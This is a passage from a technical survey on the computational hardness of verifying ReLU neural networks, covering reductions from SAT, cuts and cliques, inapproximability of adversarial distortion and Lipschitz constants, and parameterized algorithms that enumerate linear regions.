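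The converse must cover all other real inputs. Sorting the coordinates of x gives a sequence of gaps between neighbouring values. Each gap splits the vertices into those above it and those below it, and |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the total length of the gaps between xᵢ and xⱼ. Hence φ(x) is the sum, over all gaps, of the gap's length times the weight of its split. If φ(x) is positive, at least one of these splits has positive weight.

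For example, suppose a triangle has weight 2 on the edge 1–2, −1 on 1–3 and −3 on 2–3. At x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the network outputs 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.3. The gap from 0.2 to 0.4 separates vertex 2 from the others. This split has weight 2 − 3 = −1, so it contributes 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. The gap from 0.4 to 0.9 separates vertex 1 from the others. This split has positive weight, 2 − 1 = 1, so it contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The two contributions add up to the network's output of 0.3.

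Positivity is therefore NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases, in which every hidden node just subtracts one input from another. Froese and colleagues note that this also follows from a 2021 theorem by Kulmburg and Althoff about zonotopes, shapes formed by adding line segments. The hidden nodes with positive output weights define one zonotope and those with negative output weights define another. The network can produce a positive output exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second. Because the number of inputs grows with the graph, the reduction does not show whether positivity is hard for networks with few inputs, which is a question of parameterized complexity.

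To transfer the result to an input set S, one uses the fact that a network without biases scales with its input, so φ(λx) = λφ(x) for every λ ≥ 0. Choose a point z in S with a ball of radius r around it that also lies in S, and a threshold t. Adding biases gives the network

N(x) = φ(x − z) + t.

If φ is positive at some point, it is still positive when that point is shrunk to length r/2. Adding z then gives an input in S at which N exceeds t. If φ is never positive, N never exceeds t. Deciding whether N(x) ≤ t for all x in S is therefore coNP-hard, even if S and t are fixed in advance.

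Shrinking the radius in a robustness question therefore doesn't remove worst-case hardness. In these networks, the weighted sum of every hidden node is exactly 0 at z, so every node can switch between active and inactive arbitrarily close to z. If instead all the weighted sums at a point are nonzero, a small enough ball around the point has only one activation pattern, and a single linear program settles the question. The theorem applies to arbitrarily small regions only because the adversary can choose where all the nodes switch.

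### Narrow networks

All these reductions use wide layers, with at least one node per variable, clause or edge. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, an unreviewed preprint dated 6 October 2026, studies networks with a single real input and limits their width (the number of nodes in each hidden layer) but not their depth. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether some input produces a required output, for arbitrary inputs and for inputs restricted to numbers that encode truth assignments.

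| Width | Any input from 0 to 1 | Encoded assignments only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | Open | NP-complete |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The preprint's algorithm for width 1 relies on the network computing a monotone piecewise-linear function with polynomially many pieces. In fact, three pieces are enough. An inactive node outputs 0, which makes everything after it constant. The inputs for which all nodes are active form an interval, and the function is linear on this interval and constant on either side. An algorithm can compute the interval's endpoints layer by layer and check each piece separately.

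With more nodes, a deep network can run a program. Each node in a layer acts as a register that stores one number, and each layer performs one operation on the registers. The truth assignment has to fit in one register, so the preprint encodes it as a base-4 fraction with one digit per variable, 1 for true and 3 for false.

Binary digits would not work, because reading the first one requires a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. In the base-4 code, a number whose first digit is 1 lies between ¼ and ½, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between ¾ and 1. The function

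lead(x) = 1 + 8·max(0, x − ½) − 8·max(0, x − ¾)

equals the first digit in both cases and changes gradually in the gap. Then 4x − lead(x) removes the first digit and moves the others forward. Adding lead(x)/4ⁿ puts the removed digit at the end, so after n such steps the register is back to its original value.

A second register p records the result for each clause. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p with ¾ + p/4. It then goes through the digits of x and subtracts ¾ from p the first time a digit makes one of the clause's literals true. At the end, p is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. A third node does the intermediate calculations, which brings the width to 3.

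The assignment (true, true, false) has digits 1, 1, 3, so x = 16/64 + 4/64 + 3/64 = 23/64. In the formula (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃), p rises to ¾ for the first clause and returns to 0 at the first digit, because X₁ is true. As the digits rotate, x becomes 29/64, then 53/64, then 23/64 again. For the second clause, p rises to ¾ and returns to 0 only at the third digit. With the assignment (true, true, true), p never returns to 0 for the second clause, and the output is ¾.

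This handles encoded assignments, but verification also has to consider every other number from 0 to 1. To detect these other numbers, the preprint uses a function F that equals 4x − 1 from ¼ to ½, 4x − 3 from ¾ to 1, and 1 everywhere else. Each application of F removes the first digit if it is valid and otherwise sends the number to 1, where it stays. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly for the 2ⁿ encoded assignments. For n = 2, 7/16 goes to ¾ and then to 0, while 0.3 goes to 0.2 and then to 1.

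Since F jumps at ¼ and ¾, the network replaces each jump with a steep line over an interval of length ε. Some inputs that are only close to valid digit strings then pass the test, and another gadget converts them into valid ones. A fourth register carries the result of the test, which is why the proof needs width 4 for arbitrary inputs. The later layers can magnify a small deviation by a factor exponential in mn, so ε has to be as small as about 2^(−m(m + n)), up to a constant in the exponent. ε still has only polynomially many binary digits, as the reduction requires.

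*Iterated Narrow Networks*, also an unreviewed preprint, obtains hardness at width 4 by simulating a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. The network has four inputs, each between 0 and 1. One register holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position, and another holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. To move the machine one cell, the network removes the leading digit from one of these registers and puts it at the front of the other. A third register is working space.

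The fourth register marks invalid inputs. It starts at 0, increases if the machine reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. The network cannot instead round an arbitrary input to a valid encoding, because any continuous function that maps a convex region into the set of valid encodings is constant.

NP-hardness follows from the definition of NP. For any problem in NP, some machine checks a proposed certificate in polynomially many steps. The reduction builds the instance into the network, leaves the certificate's digits free and stacks enough copies of the network to cover all the steps. A valid certificate then exists exactly when some allowed input leads to an accepting state with the fourth register still at 0. If the same network runs repeatedly and the limit on the number of runs is written in binary, the problem becomes complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponentially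 long certificates.

The narrow networks that are hard to verify are unusual because they are very deep and rely on exact arithmetic with long numbers. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 variables in this encoding.

### Random noise in the weights

Some hard instances depend on nodes switching at exactly the same point, or on digits far after the decimal point. Small random changes to the weights might remove what makes these instances hard. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice, measures the expected running time after small random changes to an instance.

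An unreviewed technical report by Soltanalian from July 2026 gives a hardness result for networks with random noise added to their weights and biases. Each weight or bias q becomes q + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable drawn separately for each one. The result is rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᴮ, where B is the length of the longest number in the instance, and then clipped to the range from −2 to 2. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier, meaning one that always gives an answer and is always right, has expected running time polynomial in the network size, B and 1/σ for every starting network.

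BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every instance. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer can make the error probability arbitrarily small. Most researchers believe that BPP does not contain NP.

Soltanalian's starting network has one hidden layer with four ReLU nodes per clause, plus one node that only ensures B is large enough. For each of a clause's three literals, one node computes max(0, v − 1/2), where v is the literal's value, and has output weight 2/3. The fourth node computes max(0, a − 1/3), where a is the average of the three literal values, and has output weight −1. If k literals are true, the first three nodes contribute k/3, and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1. A satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3, and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0.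 As in Wurm's network, rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum over the unit box is one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy.

An ordinary reduction from 3-SAT would fail because of the noise. An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that satisfies all but one clause, which lowers the maximum by only 1/3, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses. Soltanalian therefore uses Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A threshold halfway between these values, at 19m/60, leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, in both cases.

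At σ = 2⁻¹¹, his bound on the expected change in the output from the Gaussian noise is about 0.009m, which is below the margin, and rounding adds very little. The total change comes from many independent terms, so it is rarely far from its expected value. The probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for the formulas in the reduction because they have at least 64 clauses.

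A fast verifier would then yield a randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm builds the network, adds noise and runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. If the verifier finds a violation, the algorithm declares the formula satisfiable. The algorithm can fail if the noise changes the answer, if the verifier runs out of time, or because a computer can only approximate Gaussian noise. The last two failures each have probability at most 1/100, so the total failure probability stays well below 1/3.

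Soltanalian points out that a network like the one for Positive Cut, with weight 1 on every edge, would support a similar argument.

The noise model does not change the input box, the output threshold or the pattern of connections. Only existing weights receive noise, and each hidden node has at most three of them. If noise also created small weights between every input and every hidden node, the bound on its total effect would grow like mn instead of m and exceed the margin, so this proof would no longer work. The noise is small and has the same absolute size for every weight. Larger noise might make verification easier.

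## Why approximate answers can be as hard as exact ones

Many verification questions are about a number, such as the largest output a network can produce on a box of inputs. The yes-or-no version is to decide whether that number exceeds a threshold. For some NP-hard problems, an approximate value is much easier to find than the exact one. For example, it is NP-hard to split a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, but assigning each vertex to a group at random puts half of the edges between the groups on average, and no split can do more than twice as well.

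An algorithm approximates a quantity within a factor α if, on every instance, it returns a lower bound of at least 1/α times the true value. Multiplying this bound by α gives an upper bound of at most α times the true value, so approximating from above is equally hard. An additive approximation with error c returns a number within c of the true value.

### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

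An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the network classifies differently from the original. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studies the minimum adversarial distortion, the size of the smallest change that produces an adversarial example. In the formal version, the network has one output F, the original input x has F(x) ≤ 0, and r₀ is the distance from x at which F first becomes positive. The paper measures distance in the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. A method that certifies a radius r proves that no adversarial example lies within distance r, and its approximation ratio is r₀/r.

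Weng and colleagues state that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) vanishes as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. At that ratio, a certified radius of 0.1 would mean only that the true distance is between 0.1 and 0.92. The theorem rules out even such a loose guarantee for large n, but it does not establish hardness at any particular network size.

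The proof reduces set cover to this problem. A set cover instance has n elements and d sets, and the task is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element. A greedy algorithm uses at most about ln n times as many sets as the optimum, and earlier theorems show that no polynomial-time algorithm does substantially better unless P = NP.

The network has one input uⱼ per set. With δ = 1/d, it first computes

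tⱼ = max(0, uⱼ − 1 + δ) − max(0, δ − uⱼ),

which is negative below δ, 0 from δ to 1 − δ, and positive above 1 − δ. For each element, the network takes the largest tⱼ among the sets that contain it. The output is the smallest of these n values, so it is positive exactly when every element belongs to some set with uⱼ > 1 − δ.

At the original input, where every uⱼ is 0, the output is −δ. Selecting a set means raising its input to just above 1 − δ, so if the smallest cover has t sets, the minimum distortion is (1 − δ)t. The factor 1 − δ is known, so any approximation of the distortion gives an equally good approximation of t.

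For example, if the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {1, 4}, then δ = ¼. The first and third sets form a cover, and the input (1, 0, 1, 0), which selects them, gives the output ¼. The input (½, ½, ½, ½) has the same ℓ₁ distance from the origin, but it makes every tⱼ 0, so the output is also 0. Selecting half of each set therefore doesn't count as a cover, which prevents real-valued inputs from undermining the reduction. The smallest cover has two sets, so the minimum distortion is 2 × ¾ = 1.5.

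The proof doesn't quite support the stated constant, because its n counts the elements to cover, and the network needs extra ReLU nodes to compute the maxima and the minimum. If the network has n² neurons, the ratio is only half the logarithm of the number of neurons, or 4.6 for 10,000 neurons. The theorem is correct up to a constant factor. The networks also get deeper as the instances grow, because they compute each maximum by comparing values in pairs.

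The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that 3-SAT with n variables cannot be solved in 2^o(n) time. Assuming ETH, Weng and colleagues also rule out algorithms that achieve this ratio in 2^o(nᶜ) time, for some constant c between 0 and 1 whose value they don't give. If c is small, the bound still allows running times far below 2ⁿ.

The NP-hard Positive Cut problem gives a stronger bound with only one hidden layer. Its network φ(x) adds up w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph with p vertices and integer edge weights w. Add an input z and a large constant R, and let

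F(x, z) = φ(x) + max(0, z − R) − 1.

At the origin, F is −1. If some split of the vertices has positive weight, its weight is at least 1, so raising the inputs on one side of the split to just above 1 makes F positive. The distortion is then at most p. If no split has positive weight, φ never exceeds 0, and F becomes positive only when z exceeds R + 1. Approximating the distortion within a factor smaller than (R + 1)/p would therefore solve Positive Cut. R can be as large as 2ᵖ because writing 2ᵖ in binary takes only p + 1 digits. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a polynomial ratio unless P = NP.

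These networks contain one enormous bias, and their nearest adversarial example may be extremely far away. The logarithmic bound is weaker, but it holds for the set-cover networks, where no weight or bias exceeds 1 in absolute value and an adversarial example always exists within distance d.

### The maximum output

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a network's largest output on a box of inputs to within any multiplicative factor. The Positive Cut network also shows this. On inputs between 0 and 1, its maximum is at least 1 if some split has positive weight, and otherwise it is exactly 0, the output at the origin. An approximation algorithm with any factor α, however large, must return a positive number in the first case and 0 in the second, so it would decide whether φ is ever positive.

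Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend this to networks with few inputs. They prove that, under the ETH, no algorithm approximates the maximum within any factor in time ρ(d)·N^o(d), where d is the number of inputs, N is the length of the instance in bits and ρ is any function. This holds for every fixed number of hidden layers, including one. Under the ETH, allowing an approximate answer therefore doesn't avoid running times whose exponent grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

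This kind of hardness depends on where zero lies. The maximum of the clause-counting network is either m or at most m − 1, and for large m these can differ by a factor close to 1. Subtracting m − 1 from the output changes the two cases to 1 and at most 0, so approximating the maximum within any factor is enough to tell them apart. In robustness questions, zero has a meaning because it marks a tie between a rival class and the predicted class.

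An additive error depends on the scale of the output, though not on where zero lies. Multiplying the output weights by 2c + 1 widens the gap between m and m − 1 to 2c + 1, so an additive error of c is hard to achieve for every constant c. Restricting the question to networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 can make it meaningful.

Dividing the clause-counting network's output by m, the number of clauses, gives such a network, and its maximum is the largest fraction of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to tell whether this fraction is 1 or at most 9/10. Approximating the maximum with an additive error below 1/20 would distinguish these two cases, so it is also NP-hard, even with two hidden layers.

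*Iterated Narrow Networks* has a related result for networks with six nodes per layer. The instance includes an input region, a target region for the output, and a tolerance δ. The answer is yes if some allowed input gives an output within distance δ of the target, and no if every output is more than 2δ away from it. An algorithm may give either answer in the remaining cases. If the target is "y is at least t", the task is to distinguish a maximum of at least t − δ from one below t − 2δ, which is an additive approximation problem.

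The preprint proves that the general problem, with arbitrary convex target regions, is NP-complete. The theorem covers both ReLU and smooth activations such as tanh. It also covers networks whose output is fed back as input up to T times, if T is written in unary (as a string of T symbols), which limits the number of iterations to the length of the instance. The tolerance δ is part of the instance and can shrink as the network grows, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that the problem is hard for any fixed tolerance.

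### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a network with one output is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. L depends on the norm used to measure the input change. The ℓₚ norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coordinate changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute coordinate change. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so the steepest region determines L.

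A known Lipschitz constant gives a robustness guarantee. If the predicted class scores g higher than another class, and this margin has Lipschitz constant L, then the other class cannot score higher at any input within a distance of g/L. For example, the three-node network that computes the larger of its two inputs has L = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. At the input (0.8, 0.3), its output exceeds the threshold ½ by 0.3, so the label "high" stays the same if each input changes by less than 0.3. No larger radius would work, because changing 0.8 to 0.5 changes the label.

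A standard quick bound on L multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. For the three-node network, it gives 2 × 3 = 6 and reduces the certified radius to 0.05.

Computing L exactly is much harder. According to Froese and colleagues, Virmaux and Scaman proved the first hardness result in 2018, and Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that even approximating L is hard. The table shows how later work extended these results.

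| Work | Hidden layers | Norms | NP-hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virmaux and Scaman, 2018 | 1 | ℓ₂ | Exact computation |
| Jordan and Dimakis, 2020 | 2 | ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ | Approximation within a factor close to the instance length |
| Froese and colleagues, 2024 | 2 | ℓₚ for every p > 0, and ℓ∞ | Approximation within any factor |
| Froese and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | ℓₚ for every p > 0, and ℓ∞ | Exact computation |

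The result for two hidden layers follows from the hardness of deciding positivity. Feeding the output φ(x) of the Positive Cut network into one more ReLU node gives max(0, φ(x)). If φ is never positive, this function is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive, so approximating it within any factor would be enough to decide whether φ is ever positive.

The proof for one hidden layer needs a different idea, because there is no second layer to set negative outputs to 0. Froese and colleagues start from a graph whose vertices have k colours and ask whether it contains a clique of k vertices, all connected to each other, with one of each colour. Their network has one input per colour and adds up T functions, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours, so T = k + k(k − 1)/2. Each function is 0 except at narrow spikes of height 1. All T functions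 can be positive at the same input only if the graph has such a clique.

The reduction adds an input y that shifts all the others, replacing each xᵢ with xᵢ + Ty. On the side of a spike, a colour's function has slope 8 in its one input, and a pair's function has slope 4 in the sum of its two inputs. Both have slope 8T along y. If the clique exists, all T functions rise together in some region, and the total slope along y is 8T². If it doesn't, every region has at least one flat function, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8. The slope along y dominates the others, so the same argument works for every norm.

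For k = 3, T is 6 and the two values are 288 and at most 280. For k = 5, they are 1,800 and at most 1,792, a gap of less than half a percent. The relative gap keeps shrinking as k grows, so this proof doesn't rule out good approximations for networks with one hidden layer.

This reduction uses k + 1 inputs, so it also shows that the problem is hard for networks with few inputs. With one hidden layer, computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the input dimension d, so an algorithm that runs in f(d) times polynomial time is unlikely to exist. Three other groups independently proved this in 2026 for ℓₚ norms with p strictly between 1 and ∞. Under the ETH, Froese and colleagues also rule out a running time of ρ(d)·N^o(d). Listing all linear regions of a network with n hidden nodes takes about nᵈ steps, so this approach is essentially optimal.

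For networks with ℓ layers, exact computation is W[ℓ − 1]-hard, and approximation within any factor is W[ℓ − 2]-hard for ℓ ≥ 3. The paper's abstract states W[ℓ − 1]-hardness for approximation too, but the corollary proves only W[ℓ − 2]-hardness. If the number of layers can grow, the problems are NP-hard even when the input dimension is fixed.

With one hidden layer, approximation is easier than exact computation. In 2026, Froese and colleagues described a randomised FPT-approximation algorithm, which guarantees an approximation ratio and runs in f(d) times polynomial time. It uses subspace embeddings, which are linear maps that approximately preserve the length of every vector in a subspace. Cao and colleagues found a deterministic algorithm the same year.

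Approximation is easier when the input dimension d is small, as a special case shows. For a network with one hidden layer, no biases and only positive output weights, the Lipschitz constant is the largest output over all inputs of length at most 1. If every such input lies within distance 0.1 of a member of some finite set of inputs, the largest output on that set is at least 90% of the true maximum. The number of inputs needed grows exponentially with d but doesn't depend on the network's size. For d = 3, 21³ = 9,261 inputs are enough.

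With two hidden layers, this advantage disappears. Approximation within any factor is then W[1]-hard, so an FPT-approximation algorithm is unlikely to exist.

### Certified bounds in practice

Certified bounds can be useful even without a guarantee that they are close to the true value. The theorems rule out only a guaranteed ratio on *all* instances, so a polynomial-time method can still be sound on every network and tight on many of them. If it certifies a radius of 0.03 and the specification requires 0.02, the verification problem is solved, whether the true distortion is 0.04 or 4.

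The 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues contains two such methods alongside its hardness theorem. The first, Fast-Lin, computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each node's weighted sum z over the allowed inputs. If l ≥ 0, the node is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive, so neither case causes any error. If l < 0 < u, Fast-Lin encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l)·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l)·(z − l).

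For l = −1 and u = 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. Combining these bounds layer by layer gives linear bounds on the output, and a binary search finds the largest radius at which they prove that the predicted class keeps the highest score. The second method, Fast-Lip, bounds the Lipschitz constant near the given input by considering the worst activation pattern separately for each component of the gradient.

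On the three-node network at (0.8, 0.3), every node is either always active or always inactive for radii up to 0.25, so Fast-Lin's output bounds are exact. Beyond that radius, the first node can switch, and the lines Fast-Lin uses to bound it introduce an error. Fast-Lin certifies a radius of about 0.276, while the true radius is 0.3.

Weng and colleagues tested both methods on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). The table gives averages over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. The certified radius is the better of the two methods' results. Where the exact distortion was unavailable, the ratio uses the distortion of the closest adversarial example an attack algorithm found, so the true ratio may be smaller.

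| Network | Norm | Certified radius | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 20 nodes per hidden layer | ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.078 (exact) | 2.5 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 20 nodes per hidden layer | ℓ∞ | 0.023 | 0.068 (exact) | 3.0 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 20 nodes per hidden layer | ℓ₁ | 4.86 | 11.48 (attack) | at most 2.4 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers, 2,048 nodes per hidden layer | ℓ₁ | 0.72 | 17.16 (attack) | at most 24 |

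On the small networks, the bounds were within a factor of about 3 of the exact values, and computing them was more than 10,000 times faster than running Reluplex. On the CIFAR network, which has more than 10,000 neurons, the smallest perturbation found by an attack was up to 24 times the certified radius, compared with ln n ≈ 9.2. Most of that gap could come from either a loose bound or a weak attack.

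A bounding method and an attack together give lower and upper bounds on the true distortion for a given network. The ratio of these bounds gives an approximation ratio for that instance without solving the problem exactly. The hardness theorems imply that, unless P = NP, any such pair of polynomial-time methods must give bounds that are far apart on some networks.

Training affects how large a radius these methods can certify. Weng and colleagues compared ordinary MNIST networks with ones trained on adversarial examples. For a 3-layer network with 1,024 nodes per hidden layer, adversarial training raised the average ℓ∞ radius that Fast-Lin certified from 0.022 to 0.173. The increase may come partly from greater robustness and partly from tighter bounds, but either way, Fast-Lin could verify specifications on the adversarially trained network that it could not verify on the ordinary one.

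## How difficulty grows with input dimension and depth

Most of the reductions so far give the network one input for each variable of a formula or each vertex of a graph, so the hard instances have many inputs. Networks that control physical systems often have only a few, such as the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, verification takes polynomial time, but the degree of the polynomial grows with the product of the two numbers. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm can avoid this growth.

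### Running time with a parameter

Parameterized complexity measures running time in terms of both the length N of the instance and a parameter k, such as the number of inputs. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·Nᶜ, where f can be any function but the exponent c does not depend on k. The larger class XP also allows running times of f(k)·N^g(k), where the exponent grows with k. Both bounds are polynomial in N for each fixed k, but the XP bound can be much larger. For N = 1,000 and k = 10, 2ᵏ·N is about a million, while Nᵏ is 10³⁰.

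Reachability is FPT if the parameter is the number r of ReLU nodes, because there are 2ʳ activation patterns and each can be checked with one linear program. Finding a clique of k vertices in a graph with n vertices is in XP, because trying every set of k vertices takes about nᵏ steps. But it is probably not FPT, because the ETH implies that no algorithm for it runs in time ρ(k)·n^o(k), for any computable function ρ.

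The W-hierarchy classifies parameterized problems by reducing them to the question of whether a given Boolean circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k ones. The weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates, meaning gates with at least three inputs, on any path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to W[t] if it reduces to this question for circuits of weft t and bounded depth. The reduction may take FPT time, but k must be bounded by a function of the original parameter.

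Clique is in W[1]. Its circuit has one input per vertex, a small gate for each unconnected pair to check that the two vertices are not both chosen, and one large AND gate that combines these checks. Dominating Set asks for k vertices such that every vertex is chosen or has a chosen neighbour. Its circuit has a large OR gate for each vertex and one large AND gate that combines them, and these two layers of large gates place the problem in W[2]. Both problems are complete for their classes.

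The class W[P] has no limit on weft or depth. The classes are nested:

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP.

FPT is known to differ from XP, so at least one of these inclusions is strict, and most researchers believe all of them are. If the ETH holds, FPT also differs from W[1], so no W[1]-hard problem has an FPT algorithm.

A reduction from Clique that proves W[1]-hardness in the input dimension must encode a large graph in a network whose number of inputs depends only on the clique size k.

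### Enumerating the regions

The weighted sum of a node in the first hidden layer is 0 on a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most O(nᵈ) cells, each with one activation pattern. In three dimensions, 100 planes create at most 166,751 cells, so most of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns of 100 nodes never occur.

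*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, a paper from 2020, already used this fact. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) chooses hyperplanes such that the network is affine (linear plus a constant) on every cell, enumerates the cells and solves a linear program on each. In their 2026 paper, Froese and colleagues give a version that works through a deep network layer by layer:

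1. Start with the whole input space as the only region, and record the weighted sums of the first hidden layer as functions of the input.
2. On each region in the list, the weighted sums of the current layer are affine functions of the input. Enumerate the cells that their hyperplanes create. Each cell determines which nodes of the layer are active.
3. Intersect each cell with the region, and use a linear program to check whether the intersection has full dimension. Discard it if it does not.
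4. On each intersection that remains, set the inactive nodes to 0 and apply the next layer's weights and biases. The result is the next layer's weighted sums on the new region. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer.
5. On each final region, the outputs are affine functions of the input. For each inequality v·y ≤ u that the outputs y must satisfy, use a linear program to maximise v·y over the allowed inputs in the region. The property holds if no maximum exceeds u.

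In the three-node network that computes the larger of two inputs, the weighted sums are x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. They are 0 on only two different lines, so the algorithm finds four regions rather than one for each of the eight patterns. The two regions above the line x₂ = 0 are the cases checked by hand in the first worked example.

Each hidden layer multiplies the number of regions by at most O(nᵈ), where n is the network's width and d is the number of inputs. An ℓ-layer network therefore has O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) regions, and the algorithm runs in time n^((ℓ−1)d)·poly(N). With width 100, three layers and three inputs, n^((ℓ−1)d) is 100⁶ = 10¹². Using the exact count of cells for each hidden layer instead of 100³ lowers the limit to 166,751², or about 3 × 10¹⁰. The table gives n^((ℓ−1)d) for other networks of width 100.

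| Inputs | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁸⁰ |

For an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, the bound on the number of linear regions is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far below the 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns but still too many to check one by one. A particular network may have far fewer regions than the bound allows, but counting them is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula, even with one hidden layer.

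Engineers do use enumeration for control systems with few inputs. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains a ReLU network V as a Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at its equilibrium. V must be 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it must not increase as the system evolves. V is affine on each region, so its minimum there is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to establish positivity. The gradient of V is constant on each region, so the system's own equations are the only nonlinear part of the condition that V must not increase.

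In one example from Yarbrough and colleagues, a network with two inputs and eight hidden nodes divides the allowed inputs into 16 regions, and the check finds violations in ten of them. Hyperlyve moves from region to region across shared boundaries and handles separate branches of the search in parallel. In their tests, it enumerated regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. A constant-factor speed-up doesn't change the exponent, however, and for a network with one hidden layer of 100 nodes, a 150-fold speed-up allows only about one extra input in the same running time.

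### Finding a clique with one hidden layer

In 2024, Froese and colleagues asked whether positivity for networks with one hidden layer is FPT in the input dimension d. They had reason to hope so, because they had found an algorithm that decides whether a single ReLU layer is injective (never maps two different inputs to the same output) in (d + 1)ᵈ·poly(N) time. The 2026 paper shows that positivity is not FPT in d unless FPT = W[1].

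The proof reduces Multicolored Clique, which was already used for the Lipschitz constant, to positivity. Multicolored Clique is the problem of finding a clique with one vertex of each of k colours. It is W[1]-hard, and under the ETH no algorithm solves it in time ρ(k)·n^o(k). The network has one input per colour, and the value of each input is meant to encode a vertex of that colour.

Each vertex gets a positive integer ω as its name. For each colour c, a penalty function p_c of the input x_c has a narrow spike at every name of that colour, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0 within a distance of 1/8 on either side. Three ReLU nodes produce one spike:

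8·max(0, x − ω + 1/8) − 16·max(0, x − ω) + 8·max(0, x − ω − 1/8).

The network also has to check that the chosen vertices are connected. This is the difficult part with a single hidden layer, because each hidden node receives only one weighted sum of the inputs, and no later layer can combine "x₁ names this vertex" with "x₂ names that one". The network therefore has to identify an edge from the sum of its two vertices' names alone. This would fail if the red vertices were named 1 and 2 and the green ones 3 and 4. Because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, an edge between 1 and 4 would make it look as if 2 and 3 were connected as well.

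Naming the vertices with numbers from a Sidon set, a set of positive integers whose pairwise sums are all different, gives each edge a different sum. Choosing the smallest possible number at each step gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, ..., which grows at most like the cube of the position, slowly enough to keep the network small. For each pair of colours, an edge function has a spike of height 1 wherever the sum of its two inputs equals the sum of the names of an edge's two vertices, and each spike extends 1/4 to either side.

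The network adds up k penalty functions and k(k − 1)/2 edge functions, each with values between 0 and 1. For k = 3, there are six functions. Suppose the graph has red vertices 1 and 2, green vertices 4 and 8, and blue vertices 13 and 21. Its edges are 2–4, 2–21, 4–21, 1–8 and 8–13, whose endpoints sum to 6, 23, 25, 9 and 21, respectively. The vertices 2, 4 and 21 form a clique. At the input (2, 4, 21), all six functions equal 1, so the output is 6. If the edge 4–21 is missing, the output at this input is 5, and no other input gives a larger output.

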